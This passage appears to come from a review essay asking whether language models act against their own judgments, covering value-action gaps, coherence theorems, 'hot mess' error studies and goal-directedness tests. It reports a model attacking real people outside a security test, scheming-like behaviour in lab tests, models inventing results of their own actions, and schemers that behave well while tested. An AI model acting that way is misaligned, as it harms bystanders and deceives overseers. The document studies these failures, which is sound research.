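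Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, argues that such inconsistencies are akrasia and offers an "Akrasia Benchmark" of 132 factual questions to measure it. A model first answers a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. It then gets the same question in other words, again after a long passage of filler, and again with what Yang calls a temptation, such as "Many people say it's London". If the model was right the first time and wrong later, Yang counts an akratic slip. The three models in the main results repeated their correct answers at least 98% of the time after rewording or filler, but only 83–97% of the time under temptation, where Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate.

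The comparison with rewording and filler strengthens the design because it shows that the pressure itself changed the answers. But the questions are about what is true, not about what to do. A model that switches from Paris to London may be deferring to what it has just read, like someone who changes her mind at the last moment. The test doesn't show that the model still judges Paris to be correct when it answers London. Yang admits that the measure is "way too simplistic", and the questions were so easy that most scores were close to the maximum.

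Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered. Scheming means pretending to share the developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. All 11 answered no, but Yang notes that many of them had shown scheming-like behaviour in tests reported by OpenAI. These results are weak evidence of akrasia, because a model can reject scheming in general without classifying what it is doing as scheming, just as Ana can value her health without thinking of it when a colleague asks her to stay late.

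### An attack the model said would be harmful

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of several models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. The attempt did no harm, according to AISI (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in simulations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

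The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. This was true in the replays but had been false in the original incident, and the reasons it gave were invalid. If it really believed the targets were simulated, it was not acting against its judgment when it attacked, since it would have thought there was nobody to harm. In that case, it should attack less often when someone tells it the target is real, as long as it believes them.

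Alternatively, the model's drive to finish its task may have led it to whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. Ana would be weak-willed in a similar way if she believed an article about ruined knees only because she wanted to stay in. An observer who has only the written reasoning can't easily tell such motivated reasoning from an honest mistake. Either way, asking the model separately about harm was a poor way to find out whether it would attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

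### Is any of this akrasia?

Akrasia requires an agent to act against a judgment it still holds. Most of these studies collect the statement and the choice in separate conversations, so the model cannot see its earlier statement when it chooses. A better test would ask the model to judge the specific options just before it chooses and again just after. If a model said it would be best not to attack, attacked in the next step without learning anything new, and then repeated its judgment, explanations simpler than akrasia would look strained. Even then, a sceptic could deny that the model has judgments or intentions at all. Shen and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "values" and "actions" only as labels for what they measure.

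Many of the values that language models state may not be values at all. One question in Xu and colleagues' test asks whether making your parents proud has been one of your main goals in life. A language model has no parents, so neither "yes" nor "no" can be a true report. The model may just produce the answer that people usually give or approve of, much as Hare thought people sometimes say "ought" when they mean only that others would say so. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar problem with traits. Nearly all models rate themselves as knowledgeable, yet they routinely state falsehoods with confidence. One lawyer was sanctioned after submitting court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Researchers could test whether a stated value is more than a stock answer by checking whether differences in what models say predict differences in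 what they choose. This would be hard with Huang and colleagues' ten models, because their choices barely differ.

Sensitivity to wording is easier to check. If a model contradicts itself as often between two wordings of the same question as between a question and a situation, the gap isn't specific to action. Xu and colleagues reworded 50 direct questions and 50 situations five times each and found that models mostly kept to their answers, more reliably for situations than for direct questions. Huang and colleagues also found that rewording shifted questionnaire scores by about 9% on average, but choices in situations by only 2.5%. Wording therefore probably explains some of the gap but not most of it, and stated values seem to be less stable than choices in situations.

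Models may also be playing roles. Xu and colleagues' situations cast the model as a career counsellor or a university president, and it may choose what it expects such a person to choose. Researchers could test this by keeping the options the same and changing only the role. In a related test, Huang and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time. They did worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, which Huang and colleagues call "role-play resistance". The largest average drop was 3.9%, in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a person who cares a great deal about achievement doesn't always pick the most ambitious option, so some of the answers marked wrong may be what such a person would choose.

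A model might also fail to notice that a value applies, like Aristotle's man who knows that dry food is good for him but doesn't have in mind that this food is dry. If so, thinking before choosing should help, but the evidence is mixed. When Xu and colleagues had models first explain the belief behind their choice, GPT-4's consistency rose from 0.76 to 0.79, while ChatGLM3's fell from 0.54 to 0.48. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), reasoning before choosing lowered GPT-4o's match between values and actions from 0.451 to 0.422. Xu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes wrote a sensible justification that did not fit what they had said before. A more direct test would be a reminder, like the one Ana's friends could give her. Researchers could quote a model's own stated value to it just before it chooses. If its choices then matched the value, it had probably overlooked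 the value before.

It is not obvious that a model should always follow its own verdict. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses the corresponding problem for beliefs, where an agent keeps a conclusion that, by its own assessment, it should drop. In the paper's example, such an agent does better than one that defers to its self-assessment, because the process that keeps its conclusions uses better information than the process that checks them. Critics can answer that the agent is just lucky, since it would ignore a correct self-assessment just as readily. Defenders of the traditional view make a similar objection about Emily when she quits her PhD.

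### When the "action" is another answer

In most of these studies, the action is an answer to a multiple-choice question, so the tests compare general statements with specific ones. A model that picks the team challenge has not organised anything for any children. It has no tedious work to put off and no plan to carry out over several days, so these tests leave out most of the ways in which Ana fails to run. The students who only imagined the mice and the electric shocks also said what they would do without having to do it.

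The two-option format also hides conflicts between values. A model that endorses loyalty and then criticises its group may rank honesty higher, but the test includes no question about honesty. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) generate scenarios in which two values conflict, so the model's choice shows which one it puts first. Also asking the model directly about the same two values would distinguish a model that fails to act on a value from one that acts on another value it considers more important.

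Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave models more freedom to act. They first asked several Anthropic models hundreds of times what they would most like to talk about. Each model then toured a virtual building with four rooms. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and insulting criticism. After the tour, the model was free to choose where to go and what to read. In later rounds, the researchers attached costs and rewards to the choices.

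The models' stated preferences correlated reliably with their choices, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. The choices were still only text in a simulated building, but the models could make many in a row. Both the preferences and the choices concerned topics of conversation, which is the kind of close match between attitude and act that Ajzen and Fishbein recommend. This test is much easier to pass than one that uses a broad value such as loyalty to predict behaviour in a quarrel within a religious group.

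## Whether greater capability closes the gap

Many of the failures described so far seem to come from limited ability. If Ana planned further ahead, forgot less and knew her own biases better, she would probably miss fewer runs. Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that a capable enough agent would come to resemble the ideal agent of decision theory, whose values and beliefs determine what it does. This is usually called the coherence argument, and it relies on the losses that inconsistent agents can suffer, as in a money pump.

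### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

The agent has A again and is 3 poorer, although it preferred what it got in every trade. If the trader repeats this for a hundred rounds, the agent loses 300.

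In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) sets out and criticises the argument that people build on such cases. A strategy is "dominated" if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices fit the maximisation of expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
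3. So their choices will fit the maximisation of expected utility.

Step 2 is plausible for losses like the one in the table. Developers often train AI systems by scoring their results, and a system that pays to end up where it started scores badly, so training should remove the habit. But this pressure is weak if the agent rarely meets anyone who offers the right sequence of swaps.

The agent can also escape the pump by giving up any one of its three preferences. If it stops preferring C to A, it ranks A first; if it stops preferring A to B, it ranks B first; and if it stops preferring B to C, it ranks C first. So even an observer who knew its old preferences and knew it would become consistent couldn't tell which option it would choose.

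### What the theorems require

Thornley's objection is to step 1. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
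- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of getting Z instead is added to both.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't involve losses or dominated strategies. Other results that people cite do, but Thornley argues that they don't support step 1 either. For example, Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they don't restrict its preferences.

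The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it cannot rank some of its options, as when Ana cannot rank her two job offers. Much of his case therefore depends on whether such an agent must lose out.

Suppose an agent has a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and cannot rank the pair against its long-lost wedding album. It might swap the pair for the album. If it cannot rank the album against the egg alone either, it might then swap the album for the egg and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require either swap. Thornley suggests that it could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

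Thornley shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The policy would also stop the agent with circular preferences from trading after one swap, but only by making it refuse B when it prefers B to C. Circular preferences are therefore harder to defend than incomplete ones.

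One objection in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* is that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. A looser definition would include any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and such results clearly exist. Another objection is that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of building the argument. These are reasonable complaints about the title, but they don't show that an agent with incomplete preferences has to suffer losses. Thornley shows that such an agent could avoid losses, but not that training would produce one that does.

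An agent that followed Thornley's policy would be hard to predict from its preferences alone. It would refuse to trade the album for the egg if it had earlier given up the egg and the dollar, but it might accept the same trade if it had owned the album all along.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in 2018. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

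AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that coherence rules out no behaviour, because the agent could have a utility function that rates whatever it did above every alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same trick to explain all of Ana's behaviour as perfectly rational. A creature that only twitches could be maximising its twitches, and the agent in the money pump could value paying 3 for a round trip. We therefore can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from its coherence unless we also know what it cares about.

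The commenter accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also argues against Shah, defending a pressure towards goals rather than a logical guarantee. The most convincing version of this reply appeals to training. If developers reward a system for finishing tasks, it is unlikely to end up valuing round trips or twitches. But that prediction rests mainly on knowing what the developers rewarded, and coherence adds only that the system will pursue it efficiently.

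A coherent agent also might not act on the values it declares. Suppose a sales agent says it values honesty but cares only about sales. Its preferences are consistent and it always acts on them, but customers who believe its claim will mispredict what it does. If claiming to be honest increases sales, a more capable agent may make the claim more convincingly. Greater capability could therefore bring its actions closer to its actual values and further from its declared ones.

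### A planner on top of reflexes

Scott Alexander suggests in *Willpower, Human and Machine* (Astral Codex Ten) that AI systems may have weakness of will. He writes that evolution first gave animals simple reflexes, then drives such as hunger, which they satisfy by working out what to do. He suspects that human willpower is a struggle between these older instincts and a planning part of the mind.

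Training could produce something similar in a machine. The system first learns quick tricks for doing its task and later develops a part that plans towards goals. At first the planner is worse than the tricks at most things, so the system learns to rely on the tricks. As the planner improves, further training should shift control to it, but the shift may be incomplete. Suppose the planner becomes better than the tricks in every kind of situation, but one kind comes up so rarely in training that the system never learns to rely on the planner there. The system could then work out the right action and still use the old trick.

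Alexander offers this as a guess and says he doesn't know how true his account of willpower is. He also thinks single-minded AIs will probably arrive eventually, so his conjecture is about what may happen before then. One could test it by checking whether a system lapses more often in situations where its early habits used to work well than in unfamiliar ones, where it has no reflex to fall back on. If it failed equally often in both, poor planning would be a better explanation.

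### Do smarter agents look less coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) goes further and proposes that agents become *less* coherent as they become more intelligent, which he calls the "hot mess theory of intelligence". To test it, he had volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning list 60 machine-learning models, living things, famous people and organisations. Five people ranked them all by intelligence and six others by coherence, meaning roughly how well their behaviour fits a single, consistent set of goals. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and machine-learning models, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

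Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment, and it measures opinions rather than behaviour. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. As he points out, a crow could be just as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand.

He also notes that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. Suppose one agent has an ability of 10 and applies 90% of it towards its goals, while another has an ability of 100 and applies 50%. The second is less coherent but applies more than five times as much ability towards its goals (50 against 9). *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes a related objection, that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence.

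### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula for probabilities.

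The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Random errors made up a larger share of all errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning had a larger share of random errors, although they were about as accurate.

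The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, a smaller share of the errors made by larger Qwen3 models was random, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

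Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, random error makes up 80% of the total. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1, so its share falls to 50%. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot average over several attempts.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high share of a model's error can be random even when the model makes very few errors, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a new one has 0.1 and 0.9. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 90%, but the new model is far more predictable. For predicting what a model will do, the amount of variance matters more than its share of the error.

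Replying to the critique, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and they revised their blog post. They still consider the link with longer reasoning very robust. Even a purely systematic error need not reveal a different goal, since a model that always gets a chemistry question wrong may just not know the answer. Another objection in the critique is that the paper assumes away models that scheme. The researchers answer that scheming would appear as bias, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on its scheme, but a schemer that behaves well throughout a test makes no errors to classify.

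Sohl-Dickstein had similarly argued in 2023 that an incoherent system shows its faults at every stage of development, whereas a very coherent one with slightly wrong goals may seem cooperative until those goals conflict with what people want.

### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with the following measure:

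goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model manages 16.5 cm, and it could reach 17 cm if it used its abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A weaker model that reaches 16 cm, the most it can, scores 1.

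To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers tested each skill separately, then simulated the model's performance if it used every skill as well in the full task as it had in the separate tests. In the tower task, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In other tasks, it had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with distracting text and with actions that went wrong at random.

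Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. More ability did not guarantee more goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build.

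In one run that looks a lot like akrasia, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them. This is closer to Ana on the sofa than most tests of language models are, because the model wrote what it should do immediately before acting. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish on time. If so, the model may have been trading accuracy against speed, as Ana trades running against finishing a report.

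Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could have built, so a lack of encouragement explains only part of the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their own actions. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

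*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent that lacks ability can appear to lack a goal. Besides studying behaviour, the researchers use probes, simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity, to recover the agent's picture of its surroundings and the steps it is planning. They can then check whether its actions make sense given that information. If an agent walks away from its goal but its internal map places the goal in that direction, it is still pursuing the goal, but with a mistaken map.

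### When agreement makes an agent worse

Making an agent always do what it judges best would not necessarily improve it, since doing what she judged best would have kept Emily in her chemistry programme. In epistemic akrasia, an agent holds a belief that it judges unjustified. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, by the philosopher Eno Agolli, shows with numbers how bringing an agent's beliefs into agreement with its judgements about what is justified can also make the agent worse.

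In Agolli's main example, an AI agent correctly reasons that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't identify an error. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but keeps believing it. A developer might want to make such an agent drop any conclusion it judges unjustified, a rule Agolli calls the veto.

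He tests the veto on 1,000 imaginary conclusions that have all received such a warning. Only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping an unsound one loses 1, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. An agent with only the warning as evidence should drop them all, since keeping them all would score −800.

But suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. It keeps a conclusion only if the signal is present. Its self-assessment has no access to this signal and relies on a separate check:

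| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent keeps it? | Agent judges it justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Failed | 57 | 44 | Yes | No |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 | No | Yes |
| Absent | Failed | 3 | 836 | No | No |

The agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. It is akratic about the 101 conclusions in the second row. The veto would remove them and lower the score to 37. The veto looks sensible because the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of the 101 that the veto would remove.

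Agolli also uses these numbers to answer the objection that such an agent is merely lucky. The agent keeps 95% of the sound conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, but only 5% of the unsound ones.

A developer could also produce agreement by making the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps. The score would stay at 50, but the agent would lose a useful warning. Of the conclusions it keeps, 44 of the 101 that its self-assessment rejects are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 that it approves. Suppose the agent now has to report its conclusions, still gaining one point for each sound report and losing one for each unsound report. It can check a conclusion first, for a deduction of 0.2 points, and withhold it if it is unsound. Reporting all 140 unchecked scores 50. Checking only the rejected ones scores 73.8, because the 39 approved conclusions add 37 points and the rejected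 ones add 57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8.

In other cases the self-assessment should override the agent's conclusion. Agolli describes an auditing agent that sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. Here the veto would fix the mistake, while training the self-assessment to agree with the conclusion would make it wrong too.

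A developer cannot tell which of these cases he is dealing with by counting disagreements. Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 conclusions, each with 100 sound ones. In both, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects everything. In one group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so the veto lowers the score from 50 to 0. In the other, 45 are sound, so the veto raises the score from −50 to 0. A developer who rewarded agreement alone would see the same improvement in both.

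Agolli therefore proposes that an agent should examine a conclusion when its self-assessment is negative, but should have to drop it only if there is evidence that doing so helps. A better fix for the agent with the signal is to let its self-assessment use the signal too. The agent would then judge the disputed conclusions slightly more likely to be sound than not, and the conflict would disappear without it dropping any of them.

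The numbers are invented, and Agolli says no current system has been shown to work like this, though some findings suggest that one could. In one study he cites, a program that read a model's internal states distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model did when asked (0.85 against 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). But the study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound, and it didn't show that the model used this information to decide which answers to keep. Agolli also cites evidence that models asked to review their own answers without outside feedback change right answers to wrong ones more often than they correct wrong ones.

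The same problem arises for values and actions. If a developer rewards a model whenever its choices match its stated values, the model may learn to act on those values or to state values that fit what it already does. Ana could likewise close her gap by running every Thursday or by no longer telling her friends that she values her health.
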